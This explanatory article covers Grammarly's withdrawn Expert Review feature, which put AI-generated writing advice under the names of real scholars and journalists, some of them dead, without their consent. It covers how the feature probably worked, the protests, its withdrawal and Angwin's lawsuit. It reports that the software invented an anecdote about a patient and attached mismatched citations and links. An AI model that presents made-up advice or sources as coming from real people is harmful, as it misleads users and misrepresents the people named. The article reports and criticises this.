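# Grammarly's Expert Review: AI writing advice under the names of living and dead scholars

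## What was Expert Review, and whose names did it use?

Expert Review was a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly that put AI-generated comments on a user's draft under the names of real scholars, authors and journalists. Grammarly's owner, now called Superhuman, launched it in August 2025 without asking the people whose names it used, some of whom were dead. In early March 2026, historians objected that the feature used the name of David Abulafia, a Cambridge historian who had died in January. Within about a week, journalists had found their own names in the feature, Superhuman had withdrawn it, and one of those journalists, Julia Angwin, had filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit that needs a court's approval to proceed on behalf of a larger group.

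### From grammar checker to AI agents

Three developers in Ukraine, Alex Shevchenko, Max Lytvyn and Dmytro Lider, launched Grammarly in 2009 as a subscription service to help students with grammar and spelling. By 2015 it had a million daily users, and it began to offer basic corrections for free and charge for other features, such as style advice and a plagiarism check. In those years, Grammarly marked problems such as a wrong preposition or a clumsy sentence and suggested a fix.

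In April 2023 Grammarly added a product built on a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Given an instruction, the trained model produces a reply one piece at a time. The same model can correct a comma, rewrite a paragraph or critique an essay, depending on the instruction. The company could therefore add new kinds of advice without building a separate program for each.

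In December 2024 Grammarly announced that it was buying Coda, which makes a collaborative document editor, and Coda's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, became head of the combined company. Grammarly raised $1 billion from the investment firm General Catalyst in May 2025, and in July it announced the purchase of an email program called Superhuman. It then took the email program's name for the whole company. Scroll.media's *Grammarly Changes Its Name* (2025) dates the change to 29 October. In Grace Snelling's *Exploring Grammarly's transition to Superhuman*, Mehrotra compared it to swapping the names of a 16-year-old and an 11-year-old. Grammarly became one of the renamed company's products. The announcement (Grammarly, 2025) listed three others: Coda, the email program (now Superhuman Mail) and an AI assistant called Superhuman Go.

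Casey Newton, one of the journalists named in Expert Review, took all this as a sign of trouble. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he argued that a standalone writing assistant was a fine business in 2009 but is a commodity in 2026, when anyone can paste a draft into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and get a better edit than Grammarly's core product gives. Newton is not neutral, since he has a grievance and, as he disclosed, his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. But the commercial problem is easy to see, and it is one reason a company might want famous names. Many people would like to write like John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, but Newton doubted that anyone aspires to write like Grammarly. Nobody outside the company knows how much this influenced its decision to use the names.

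*Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026) cites Grammarly's own claims of 40 million daily users and $700 million in annual revenue. Press reports repeat the 40 million, but that figure covers all of Grammarly, and far fewer people must have opened Expert Review. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the feature "had very little usage" but gave no number (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, 2026).

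### Launch, price and advertising

Grammarly announced Expert Review in a press release of 18 August 2025, though some aggregator sites wrongly date it to 2024. It was one of eight "agents" that would work inside docs, the company's new document editor. AI developers usually use "agent" to mean a language model that carries out a task over several steps with some independence, for instance by searching the web, running a program and checking the result. Grammarly used the word more loosely. Its *Expert Review*, the product page from September 2025, defined agents as "smart digital helpers that take action for you", and added that they worked only when the user engaged them. Each had a single job, such as looking for sources to cite, predicting how a reader would react, or paraphrasing. Newton thought most of the dozen tools he found in the paid product, Expert Review among them, amounted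 to a ChatGPT prompt turned into a button.

The AI Grader, another of the eight tools, also drew on real people. It estimated what mark a paper would get and, according to the press release, used "publicly available instructor information" to do so. Kieran Barker's *Grammarly Revisited* (2025), a review published by Carleton College, found that the grader tended to focus heavily on the instructor's research field. A paper on Shakespeare might lose marks for not mentioning Tolstoy if the professor specialised in Russian literature.

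The August press release did not indicate that real people's names would appear. It promised "subject-matter expertise" and feedback tailored to the user's field, and gave the example of a marketing director checking a product announcement against current industry practice. The product page a month later was more open, with the headline "Feedback inspired by real experts". It described using Expert Review as something that "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side". It also carried two testimonials, one from a legal assistant who had used the agent on a research proposal and compared its suggestions to a mentor's advice. A support page that Newton read in March 2026 went further and offered "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts", but disclaimed any affiliation a few hundred words below. Superhuman also listed *Expert Review* in its own online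 store with the mark "Verified", which the store reserves for agents that a human has reviewed for quality and support.

Sources differ on who could use the feature. Angwin's complaint describes a tool for paying customers, and Victor Tangermann wrote in *Grammarly Is Pulling Down Its Explosively Controversial Feature That Impersonates Writers* that it required the Pro plan, at $12 a month, after a free trial. Grammarly's own page, however, states that free users could see up to five suggestions a day. A test by the German technology site heise online supports this. Malte Kirchner reported in *After criticism* that the feature worked with a free account on texts of at least 150 words, but that after a few free demonstrations users needed Pro to see and insert the proposed wording. One proposal, under the name of the journalism scholar Marlis Prinzing, was behind the paywall. So anyone with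 an account could see the names, but subscribers could see more of the advice.

Times Higher Education noted that Grammarly's website lists Stanford, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania among its clients. Many institutions in Britain and the United States also direct their students to the software. The agents became available in a test version on business and education plans in November 2025. A student could therefore see a professor's name in Expert Review through a licence that the professor's own university had paid for, although no such case is known.

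Grammarly has since edited its launch announcement. In July 2026, the version on its blog still mentioned eight agents but listed seven (Grammarly, 2025). The company had also changed the "expert-level feedback" it originally promised students to "high-quality feedback".

### The named experts

No outsider has a full list of the names. Grammarly did not publish one or offer a way to search, as Defector complained in *Vindicated at last in my years-long loathing of Grammarly*, so writers had to sign up, run texts through the tool and see who appeared. Angwin's complaint puts the number of people at "hundreds" "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. There may never have been a fixed list. The product page of September 2025 invited users to type in the names of experts they wanted to hear from, but when Newton tried the tool in March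 2026, he could not choose a reviewer and could only click on topics the software suggested.

Outsiders learned what they know from people who pasted in drafts and recorded the results. The names tended to match the subject of the draft. Jill Walker Rettberg (2026), in *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, described trying the tool with Kishonna Gray, who studies race and video games. They had Grammarly generate a 1,000-word essay on Black game studies, then asked for an expert review, and Gray's name came up. Walker Rettberg also saw the AI critic Kate Crawford, the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles and Helen Sword, who writes guides to academic prose. She could not get the software to produce a version of herself.

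Times Higher Education found that the academics ranged from the psychologist Steven Pinker to much more obscure scholars. Newton's drafts about the technology industry brought up Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the phrase "surveillance capitalism", the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. He joked that Grammarly seemed to look for the experts most certain to hate the feature. The subject matter could explain the selection, since he had pasted in a report on a protest at OpenAI, and people who write about such things are often critics of the industry.

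Abulafia was one of several dead people whose names the feature used. When Barker submitted an old paper on one of Plato's dialogues, the tool suggested illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the inspiration to John Dewey, an American philosopher who died in 1952. Other users saw the names of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, and the feminist writer bell hooks, who died in 2021. Kirchner found the name of Wolf Schneider, a German journalist who died in 2022.

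The celebrities most accounts mention are the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist and broadcaster Neil deGrasse Tyson. Tangermann reported that when the copy editor Benjamin Dreyer pasted in lorem ipsum, the meaningless mock Latin that designers use to fill a page, he still got tips under the names of King and others.

Technology journalists make up the longest published list, partly because they went looking for names. Stevie Bonifield of The Verge, whose findings Newton quoted, found Kashmir Hill of The New York Times, Mark Gurman and Jason Schreier of Bloomberg, Lauren Goode of Wired and several games and gadget journalists, including Wes Fenlon of PC Gamer. Some of the descriptions gave outdated job titles. The Decoder's *Grammarly's AI writing tips claim inspiration from experts who never agreed* added Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief. In his own tests, Newton found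 Carreyrou, Angwin and Kara Swisher, a veteran Silicon Valley reporter and his former landlord. In Germany, Kirchner found Wolfgang Blau, a former editor-in-chief of Zeit Online, and the reporter Cordt Schnibben.

The complaint also names Julie Brill, a former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. She was later the chief privacy officer of Microsoft.

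These people have little in common beyond a body of public writing or speech on some subject. Few are known for teaching others how to write, though the feature gave writing advice under their names. None is known to have agreed to this. Times Higher Education reported that none of those listed appeared to have given permission, and Superhuman did not answer when heise online asked whether it had consulted or informed the German-speaking experts. The company did bring in other outside expertise by agreement. Superhuman Go, the assistant it introduced in October 2025, came with agents from partner companies, including Radical Candor, which trains managers to give feedback. Expert Review appeared beside these agents as Grammarly's own product.

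### David Abulafia

The protest began over the use of the name of David Abulafia, a historian of the Mediterranean. Born in Twickenham in 1949, he joined Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, as a research fellow at 24 and remained a fellow there for more than 51 years. He was the university's Professor of Mediterranean History from 2000 to 2017. His early work dealt with medieval trade and the kingdom of Sicily. He later reached a wide public with *The Great Sea* (2011), a history of the Mediterranean, and *The Boundless Sea* (2019), a history of the oceans that won the Wolfson History Prize.

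Fernand Braudel, the French historian whose study of the sixteenth-century Mediterranean had shaped the field, influenced Abulafia early on. But Abulafia came to think that Braudel's emphasis on deep structures left too little room for the choices people make, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *David Abulafia, distinguished and pioneering historian and campaigner against anti-Jewish racism*. In later life he also wrote against British membership of the European Union and the return of the Elgin Marbles to Greece.

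Abulafia died suddenly on 24 January 2026, aged 76 (Gonville and Caius College, *David Abulafia (1949-2026)*, 2026). By March, a post reproduced by Super Punch (2026) named him among the experts under whose names Grammarly offered to review users' writing.

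## How did the feature turn a draft into advice under a scholar's name?

Expert Review appeared in a panel beside the user's text, along with Grammarly's other agents. In Grammarly's docs editor, the user wrote or pasted in a draft and clicked an icon on the right of the screen. The user didn't have to write a prompt, the instruction that someone gives a language model. Grammarly advertised this as an advantage of all its agents, saying they would eliminate "the guesswork of crafting the right prompts".

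### What appeared on the screen

Angwin's complaint gives the most detailed account of what came next. The software first displayed two progress messages, "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". It then showed the words "Applying ideas from" and a name, with a short biography. Angwin's biography described her as an investigative journalist, a Pulitzer Prize finalist and a former editor-in-chief of The Markup, the newsroom she founded in 2018. It also credited her with "notable works on digital privacy and accountability".

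Comments then appeared next to specific passages of the draft, each with an expert's name and a few words of advice. Those under Angwin's name included "Lead with personal stake", "Sharpen the opening", "Frame legal stakes succinctly", "Simplify technical tracker description" and "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront". The first two would fit almost any article, but the last two only make sense for a draft that describes a tracker and a crowd-sourced method. The software was therefore responding to the text of the draft.

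When the user clicked on a comment, a longer suggestion opened, with a note that the "suggestion is inspired" by the named person. The user could then press a button to insert an example of the proposed change, so the tool could write part of the draft as well as advise on it. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* recounts a case that Angwin described in The New York Times. Under her name, the software proposed replacing the factual opening sentence of an investigative article with an anecdote about Laura, a patient whose medical privacy had been breached. The software had invented Laura and her story, and one click would have inserted the anecdote into the article.

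The notes often credited a specific work. When Newton submitted his colleague's report on the OpenAI protest, a comment under John Carreyrou's name suggested opening with sensory imagery, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers". It credited *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou's book about Theranos. According to the note, he draws readers in with vivid details before he turns to dates and context. Another comment, under Kara Swisher's name, suggested adding a digression to the story and credited her podcast. A note under Nilay Patel's name suggested putting more emotional words into a headline about a smartwatch and credited The Vergecast, a podcast he co-hosts. Patel read out that note in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, an interview with Mehrotra.

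In the version that Barker tested in October 2025, suggestions appeared one at a time, paragraph by paragraph, and the user approved or discarded each one. Early users may also have been able to choose their reviewers. The option to type in names, which Grammarly advertised in September 2025, was under a "Choose Experts" button at the top right, and users could add experts to get another round of comments. If the button worked as described, the company had removed it by the time Newton tested the feature, so he could use only the topic tags. One of these brought up an offer of experts in "media ethics".

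### Comments, links and the disclaimer

Grammarly also works inside other companies' programs, including Google Docs. Expert Review's comments could appear there in the margin, where colleagues comment on a shared document. The Verge's *Grammarly is using our identities without permission* includes a screenshot of a draft article in Google Docs with a comment under Patel's name. Stevie Bonifield, who ran the test, works for Patel, so a real comment from him there would have been ordinary. Both The Decoder and eWEEK's *Grammarly’s AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* (2026) noted that a user could easily mistake such a comment for one written by a person.

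Other details of the design strengthened that impression. In Newton's test, Swisher's name appeared in blue next to the text, with nothing beside it to show that software had written the advice. Patel told Mehrotra that the names also had small check marks that made them look official. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026) mentions a "verified-style checkmark icon" too. On social networks, a mark like that has often meant that the platform has confirmed who owns an account, but the people named here had not heard of the feature.

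Mehrotra defended the design mainly by saying that it gave credit. He told The Verge that every suggestion named a specific work and linked back to its author. But some links led to archived copies, spam sites or pages that did not match the source, according to eWEEK's summary of The Verge's tests. Nobody has published a count of the bad links. A link to the wrong page made it harder for users to check whether the expert had ever written anything like the advice, because the link was their quickest way to do so.

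According to the disclaimer, references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by the people named. It appeared near the bottom of the support page that Newton read, and may also have appeared in the product. Particle's *Grammarly’s ‘Expert Review’ Credits AI Edits to Real People Without Their Consent*, a digest of other outlets' reports, describes a small, similar notice in the interface, and Mehrotra mentioned disclosures at the top and bottom of the panel.

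These accounts can all be true. The panel may have carried a notice while the comment next to the text showed only a name, so a user who looked mainly at the comments could easily have missed it. In the notice, Grammarly denied that the named experts endorsed the product, but did not tell readers that the experts had not written the comments. The word "inspired" in the expanded note came closer to making this clear, but users had to click to see it.

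### Persona prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Quite different methods could have produced the same screens. Developers can make a language model write like a particular person in several ways, some of which take much more work per person than others.

The cheapest method is persona prompting, which is telling a general model to answer as a named person would, without further training. It works because the training text includes writing by and about well-known people, so a name in the prompt changes which words the model is likely to produce. Lance Ulanoff tried this for TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature*. He gave Google's Gemini a link to a news story and asked what Lance Ulanoff would say if he were editing it. Gemini compared the story with the way he might have approached it and drafted a social media post in his voice. He then asked the same question about Patel and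 Stephen King, and each time got an equally detailed analysis and a conclusion in that man's style.

A company can build a product on this with a single prompt that has a blank for the name. It can first have the model choose the experts who would be most useful for a given draft, then prompt it for comments in the manner of each. Hundreds of names take no more preparation than one, because nobody at the company has to collect anything about the people. But the model has only what it retained from training, which may be very little for an obscure scholar.

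With retrieval, the software looks up documents before the model answers and puts passages from them into the prompt along with the user's draft. A retrieval version of Angwin's reviewer might search for her articles on online tracking, select a few relevant paragraphs and ask the model to derive advice from them. To cover hundreds of experts, the company would need either a searchable store of everyone's work or a web search for each request. The web search is much easier to set up, but it mostly finds what is free online. For many historians, that means abstracts, book reviews and a university profile, and rarely the books themselves.

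Grammarly was using something like this in the AI Grader. According to Barker, the tool gathered information about an instructor by searching the web for syllabi, assignments and reviews on RateMyProfessor, a site where students rate their teachers. So the company could combine a web search with an imitation of a real person.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train an existing model further on a chosen body of text, such as one author's collected works, which adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The model then tends to write like those texts even when the prompt does not ask for it. To do this for hundreds of experts, a company would have to gather and clean enough text by each of them, run the training hundreds of times and keep every version available. Engineers can make this easier by training a small add-on for each person and plugging it into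 one shared model, but the company would still have to decide in advance whom to imitate and get hold of their work.

### Did each scholar have a separate model?

Some critics thought Grammarly had built a separate model for each scholar. Vanessa Heggie, one of the historians who protested in March 2026, described "little LLMs" (large language models) built from scholars' scraped work, meaning material copied automatically from websites. A post reproduced by Super Punch similarly accused Grammarly of generating "miniature LLMs based on academic work" and gave Abulafia as an example. Taken literally, this would mean fine-tuning an existing model for each scholar or training a small one from scratch. Training from scratch is hardly practical, since even a prolific historian publishes a few million words at most and developers train general models on trillions.

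Superhuman said that its underlying language model surfaced expert content, which suggests that one model was used for all the experts. "Surfaced" could mean that the software searched for an expert's writings or that the model generated something from its training.

In Mehrotra's interview with The Verge, Patel asked whether Grammarly had a set group of names or the software was making them up. "It came right from the popular LLMs," Mehrotra replied. He compared the feature to giving Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT a piece of writing, asking who would be most useful to comment on it, and then asking for feedback based on those people's most interesting works. This is more or less the two-step persona prompting described above. Later in the interview, he said that his company sits "on top of the models."

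Mehrotra had a reason to describe it this way, since Angwin had already sued and it helps the company if Expert Review looks like something any chatbot does. But other details he gave support his description. He said the team behind the feature was "probably a product manager and a couple engineers", which would be a very small group to build and maintain hundreds of separate models. When Patel asked whether the company knew how often each name had come up, Mehrotra said it had logged all the interactions but they were "not tagged that way". If each expert had had a separate model, the software would have had to pick the right one every time, and the company could probably have counted the uses of each name easily.

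The best evidence that the feature did not use a separate model for each person is that users could type in a name. A company cannot fine-tune a model in advance for someone it has not thought of, and collecting that person's works and training on them would take far longer than a user would wait for a comment. With persona prompting, the software only has to copy the typed name into the prompt.

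The outdated job titles also fit this explanation, since a model that relies on training text collected months or years earlier would likely produce them, though a careless web search could produce the same errors. The tips Dreyer got for his mock Latin fit as well, since a general model told to suggest reviewers will usually name somebody, even if the draft has no subject to match.

Grammarly's *Deliver your best work with AI agents* seems to point the other way, describing the company's agents as "fine-tuned to give you substantive, quality feedback". But the page is about the agents in general, including those that find citations and predict readers' reactions, and it does not mention models of individual people. "Fine-tuned" may be advertising language. Even if Grammarly meant it technically, it could have fine-tuned one model to give better feedback and then prompted that model with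 any number of names.

It is harder to tell whether the feature also used retrieval. Grammarly advertised feedback "based on publicly available expert content", and its product page invited users to tailor the sources that the AI drew on. The notes also had links, which retrieval could explain. But the examples that Newton and Patel published credit a whole book or podcast, without quoting a passage or pointing to an episode. The note on *Bad Blood* describes Carreyrou's style in terms that a model could have picked up from reviews of the book. If the software had given the model pages to work from, the advice would probably show some trace of them.

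The bad links do not settle the matter, because they could have come from a web search that returned a spam site or from a model that reproduced an address it saw in training, which a spammer may have taken over since. Links to unrelated pages suggest that, in those cases at least, the advice did not come from the page it cited. The software may have generated the comment first and looked for a link afterwards. Walker Rettberg found a similar problem with Grammarly's suggested citations, which appear to come from a different agent. In *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, she described a claim about how much promotional writing is in language models' training data. Grammarly offered two sources for it, one on the use of such models in scientific writing and the other on how many people had used them. Both were on the general topic, but neither supported the claim.

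The evidence favours persona prompting of a general model, possibly with web search, and there is no good evidence that any scholar had a separate model. Angwin's complaint alleges that Grammarly was analysing her work and drawing conclusions about what advice she would give. If the feature relied on persona prompting, most of that analysis had taken place earlier, when other companies trained their models on text that probably included hers. Newton assumes that most of his published work is already in those models. If persona prompting is the right explanation, Heggie was wrong about the "little LLMs" but largely right about the scraping, although the model developers would have done most of it before Grammarly added the names.

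Newton also wrote that Grammarly had "curated a list of real people", which conflicts with Mehrotra's account. The company might have filtered the names the model generated, for example to exclude people likely to sue, but there is little sign of this in the names that came up.

Superhuman could clear up most of this by publishing the prompt, but it has not. It also has not disclosed which models it used, whether the software searched the web, how it chose the links or whether anyone checked the biographies. Because of the lawsuit, Mehrotra would not tell Patel how many times Patel's name had appeared. He said only that it was "a very small number for basically everybody". He expects the company will have to produce its logs in court.

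## How did the feature come to light, and why was it withdrawn?

Superhuman offered Expert Review for more than six months with no known public protest. Then, on 1 March 2026, a historian posted a screenshot. By the evening of 11 March, the company had switched the feature off, apologised for it and been sued over it.

### Six quiet months

A few people did come across the names in that time. When Barker reviewed Grammarly's new tools for Carleton College in October 2025, he called Expert Review the first of its "truly bizarre features", but his complaint was that the advice was basic and too general. The software seemed to work from the subject of a paper and ignore what its author was trying to do. He did not object to AI-generated advice appearing under the name of John Dewey, a dead philosopher, although he raised the issue of consent elsewhere in the review, warning that the AI Grader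 might draw on material about instructors that someone had uploaded without asking them.

Jill Walker Rettberg also noticed the names. She wrote in *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* that she had signed up to see how the citation finder worked and was surprised to find reviews under the names of real people. Her screenshots of the citation finder date from 18 February, and she published her account on 12 March, after the feature was gone. She guessed that most of the academics she follows do not use Grammarly.

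That guess would explain much of the silence. The people with the best reason to object were established writers and scholars, who had little need of a grammar checker, and Grammarly did not tell them it was using their names. A student who saw a comment under a professor's name had no particular reason to write to the professor. Even people who searched for their own names could fail to find them. In a passage that Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* reproduced, Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic described trying to bring up her name, which The Verge had already seen in the tool. She pasted in many of her own articles and several fakes that a chatbot had written for her, and her boss had two other chatbots write essays for the same purpose, but Grammarly kept suggesting other people.

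The feature seems to have received little attention inside the company either. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said he had not spent any time looking at it before the backlash. The Present Age pointed out that Superhuman has about 1,500 employees and that apparently none of them had asked whether to contact the experts first. TechRadar said the company had buried the feature so deeply that many users never noticed it.

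### Krebs, Heggie and the first reports

Verena Krebs, a medieval historian at Ruhr University Bochum, seems to have found the names by accident. Super Punch copied an unattributed post by a non-native speaker who writes mainly in English and had once used Grammarly to check prepositions and catch convoluted sentences. Opening it "for the first time in forever", the writer found it offering to "summon colleagues both living and dead" to review the piece. TechRound attributes almost the same words to Krebs, so the post is very probably hers. According to Futurism, she shared a screenshot in which the experts on offer included David Abulafia, who had died five weeks earlier.

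Vanessa Heggie, who teaches the history of science and medicine at Birmingham, wrote on LinkedIn that Grammarly was offering reviews by "living and dead academics" without anyone's explicit permission.

It is not certain whether Krebs or Heggie wrote first. Futurism credits Krebs with raising the issue "on Sunday". Its article was online by Wednesday 4 March, which puts her post on 1 March. TechRound also begins with Krebs, but it quotes the same five scholars as Futurism in the same order, so it may have followed Futurism's account. It does include words from Krebs's post that Futurism left out, which suggests that its writer had looked at the post itself. Neither outlet dates Heggie's post, though it must have been up by the time Futurism quoted it. The Present Age mentions neither historian and says that Wired broke the story. Krebs has the better claim to being first because only her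 post has a date, but that would change if Heggie's turned out to be earlier.

The two historians were writing for different audiences on different subjects. The news spread quickly among academics, and a Bluesky post by another historian, Claire Aubin, went viral. Other Bluesky users compared the feature to necromancy, and Futurism opened its report with that word.

Wired published Miles Klee's article on 4 March, under a headline about AI reviews from "your favorite authors", dead or alive. Klee said that the people on the list had nothing to do with the reviews, and quoted the disclaimer. The article reached people who had never heard of Abulafia, partly because it mentioned Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson.

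At this stage the company defended the feature by repeating what the product already said, that the experts had only inspired the suggestions. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, later told Times Higher Education that this was "garbage". Nobody has reported any change to the feature in the first week of March.

### The journalists and the opt-out

After reading Wired's report, Stevie Bonifield of The Verge tried the tool and found that one of the experts was "my boss", Nilay Patel. The Verge published the discovery on Friday 6 March. Besides members of its own staff, Bonifield listed fourteen journalists who worked elsewhere, including three who had once worked at The Verge. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* passed on the news the same day. The journalists were objecting to the use of their own names, whereas Krebs and Heggie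 had objected mainly on behalf of other people, one of whom was dead. The journalists also had large audiences and editors who wanted the story.

Casey Newton was on Bonifield's list. He spent part of the following Monday, 9 March, testing the tool, and asked to interview Mehrotra. The company declined, but told him that experts could now opt out by emailing a dedicated address. It also sent a statement, which Newton printed in full. The company thanked people for "thoughtful questions about the functionality and the experts surfaced". It said it had designed the agent to help users "discover influential perspectives and scholarship", and wanted to give the experts "greater control over whether their name is used". It agreed that it could improve the product for both users and experts, and said it aimed to do so. It did not apologise or offer to ask experts before using their names.

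The address was open by 9 March, when Newton published it in a column that Julia Angwin remembers reading that night. The Verge gave a later date, reporting on 11 March that the company had launched it "yesterday", in a passage excerpted in beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*.

People could opt out only if they knew that they were in the tool, and Grammarly had no list for them to check. The dead could not opt out at all. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) joked that the opt-out must have been a great relief to them, and to living writers who do not follow AI news closely. The opt-out also left the work of removal to the people named. The television critic Maureen Ryan, who was busy with a book, learned from the news that the tool was using her name. In an open letter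 published on 10 March, she objected to having to take time out of her day to tell the company that this was wrong.

If the names came from a general language model, as Mehrotra later said, the company also had no list of experts to delete someone from. It would have had to keep a list of blocked names and check each of the model's suggestions against it. Such a filter would be easy to build, but it would protect only people who asked to be removed.

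### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

Angwin found her own name in Newton's column. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) writes that she posted about her outrage on Bluesky. One friend texted her to suggest a claim over the use of her name and likeness. That field of law was new to her, and she looked it up with web searches and AI summaries. Another friend sent screenshots and videos of the comments under her name. She then hired Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who a decade earlier had brought civil rights suits against large technology companies based on her reporting. He filed an 18-page complaint in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Angwin remembers the day as a Thursday, but the court's stamp is dated Wednesday 11 March, less than two days after she had read the column.

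Superhuman announced the withdrawal on the same Wednesday. Ailian Gan, its director of product management, told The Verge that the company had decided to disable Expert Review while it "reimagined" the feature. In the new version, experts would have "real control" over how the software presented them and could choose not to be included. Gan said the company had "clearly missed the mark" and apologized.

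Mehrotra apologized on LinkedIn. He wrote that the company had fallen short and that over the past week it had received "valid critical feedback" from experts concerned that the agent "misrepresented their voices". He repeated Monday's line about influential perspectives and scholarship almost word for word. He also wrote that the agent had been meant to help experts "build deeper relationships with their fans", although the experts had not known about it. He hoped experts would in future "choose to participate" and control their own business model.

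On Wednesday the company proposed to include only people who agreed, whereas on Monday it had planned to include them until they objected. But it presented the withdrawal as a pause for redesign, and Mehrotra apologised for misrepresenting the experts, not for failing to ask them. After the lawsuit became public, he said in a statement to Times Higher Education that the company was sorry and would rethink its approach, but that the legal claims were "without merit" and it would defend itself strongly.

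### Which came first on 11 March?

Mehrotra also told Times Higher Education that the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed her claim, and the newspaper's account agrees. Engadget first reported the withdrawal and added the lawsuit in an update at 5:34 p.m. Eastern time, which supports his account but shows only the order in which Engadget heard of the two events. Tangermann, in *Grammarly Forgot to Mention Something in Its Giant Apology*, puts the filing on Wednesday afternoon, around the same time as Mehrotra's post, and says Gan gave Wired her statement just before it.

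Other reports place the lawsuit before the removal. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down ‘Expert Review’ after pushback from the real experts* (2026), updated late that evening, reports that Superhuman disabled the feature "soon after" Angwin sued. TechRadar wrote that the suit appeared to have triggered the removal, but also reported that Mehrotra insisted the removal came long before the suit. It can't have come long before, because the company was still planning to improve the feature on Monday and both events happened on Wednesday.

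The complaint is little help in working out whether the lawsuit or the withdrawal announcement came first. Angwin's lawyers wrote that Superhuman "continues to use" the names, and they did not mention a withdrawal. They may have filed the complaint before the announcement, or finished it before the announcement and filed it unchanged afterward. The court's stamp does not show the time of filing. The announcement probably came first, by a few hours at most.

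### Why did the company change its mind?

If that order is right, the filing did not cause the withdrawal, though the prospect of a lawsuit could have. Angwin had been complaining in public since Monday night, and Kara Swisher had called the company's executives "rapacious information and identity thieves" in Newton's column. Wired, which first reported the suit, was in touch with Superhuman shortly before the filing, but nobody has said whether its reporter or Angwin's lawyers told the company that a suit was coming. Tangermann emphasized that Mehrotra left the suit out of his apology. But if Mehrotra posted the apology before the filing, there was no suit to mention, and he may not have known that one was coming.

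The academics' protest alone had little visible effect. More than a week passed between Krebs's post and the company's first concession. It came on the first working day after The Verge found its own staff in the tool, and the company told Newton and The Verge about it, both of whom had a personal stake. This suggests that the journalists got the company to break its silence and offer the opt-out. They might never have looked without the historians, though, since Bonifield was following up Wired's report, which came out three days after Krebs's post. Mehrotra's phrase "over the past week" reaches back roughly to Wired's article, but he may not have meant it precisely.

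It is harder to explain why Superhuman withdrew the feature only two days after offering the opt-out. Legal risk could explain the speed. The company's lawyers would probably have advised it to stop quickly, because the New York statute that Angwin relies on lets a jury award extra damages when a company has knowingly used someone's name without consent. After 9 March, Superhuman could hardly have argued that it was unaware of the objections. Bad publicity could explain the speed just as well. Newton's column spread widely, more of the people named in the tool spoke up, and reporters were pointing out that dead people could not opt out.

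Mehrotra's own explanation, which he gave Patel in an interview later that month, was that he had looked at the feature and decided, "This is off-strategy for us." That is convenient for someone defending a lawsuit, since it makes the withdrawal an ordinary product decision rather than an admission. But it may also be partly true. If hardly anyone used Expert Review, as he says, the company lost little by dropping it, and its chief executive would have needed little persuading once the complaints reached him. If he had not heard about the earlier protest, that would also explain why it failed.

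In the subheading of Platformer's *I have been released from my responsibilities as an unwilling editor*, Newton attributed the end of the feature to the lawsuit and to some overdue reflections by the chief executive. The dates don't show how much each contributed. Internal company messages from 9 to 11 March might, if the court case makes them public.

### After the withdrawal

On Friday 13 March, Angwin published an essay in The New York Times calling for a federal law to protect people's control over the commercial use of their identity. In her newsletter the next day, she wrote that many people had asked her how to find out whether they had been in the tool. She could not tell them, and with the feature gone, they could no longer check by running a draft through it. She hoped her lawyers would obtain a list from Superhuman during the case.

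In an interview with Patel that The Verge published on 23 March, Mehrotra conceded that Expert Review "was not a good feature" and had served neither experts nor users. But he maintained that the legal claims had no merit and still defended the use of the names as attribution.

He also described a replacement for the feature. On 11 March he had told Times Higher Education that the company was working on a version of Expert Review with more benefit for both sides. By the time of the interview, he was describing something closer to a marketplace. Experts would build AI agents of themselves and offer them in Superhuman's store, keeping 70 per cent of the revenue while the company took 30 per cent. He compared this to YouTube, where people choose to publish and decide how to earn money from it. He said the original idea came from conversations with YouTubers and a prominent author, who had told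 him how hard it was for experts to stay connected with their audiences.

To show what an expert might earn, Mehrotra used the "1,000 true fans" rule of thumb, in which a thousand people who each pay $100 a year bring in $100,000 a year. If all those payments went through the store on the terms he described, the expert would keep $70,000, but would also have to build the agent and find the subscribers. When Patel asked why the company had used his name without paying him if it had such a system in mind, Mehrotra answered that it did not have the system at the time. He ended by inviting Patel to work with him on an agent.

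The Present Age objected that the company had taken people's names and was now asking them to do more work to be paid. That is a fair complaint about the past use of their names, for which the plan offers no compensation. But the plan would at least remove the main grievance in future, because the store would include only people who had chosen to be there. TechRadar expected the plan's progress to depend on the outcome of Angwin's lawsuit.

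In June 2026 Superhuman bought GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The purchase has no known connection with Expert Review. The company already sold software for writing with AI, for making AI-generated text sound more natural, and for detecting it. Barker had tested Grammarly's detector the previous October and found it fairly good at spotting AI-written prose, though poor with lists and short notes. It even caught passages he had put through Grammarly's own "humanizer".

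Superhuman is not known to have relaunched the feature in any form. In October 2026, Grammarly's website listed other agents but not Expert Review.

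## What did scholars object to, and how strong are the objections?

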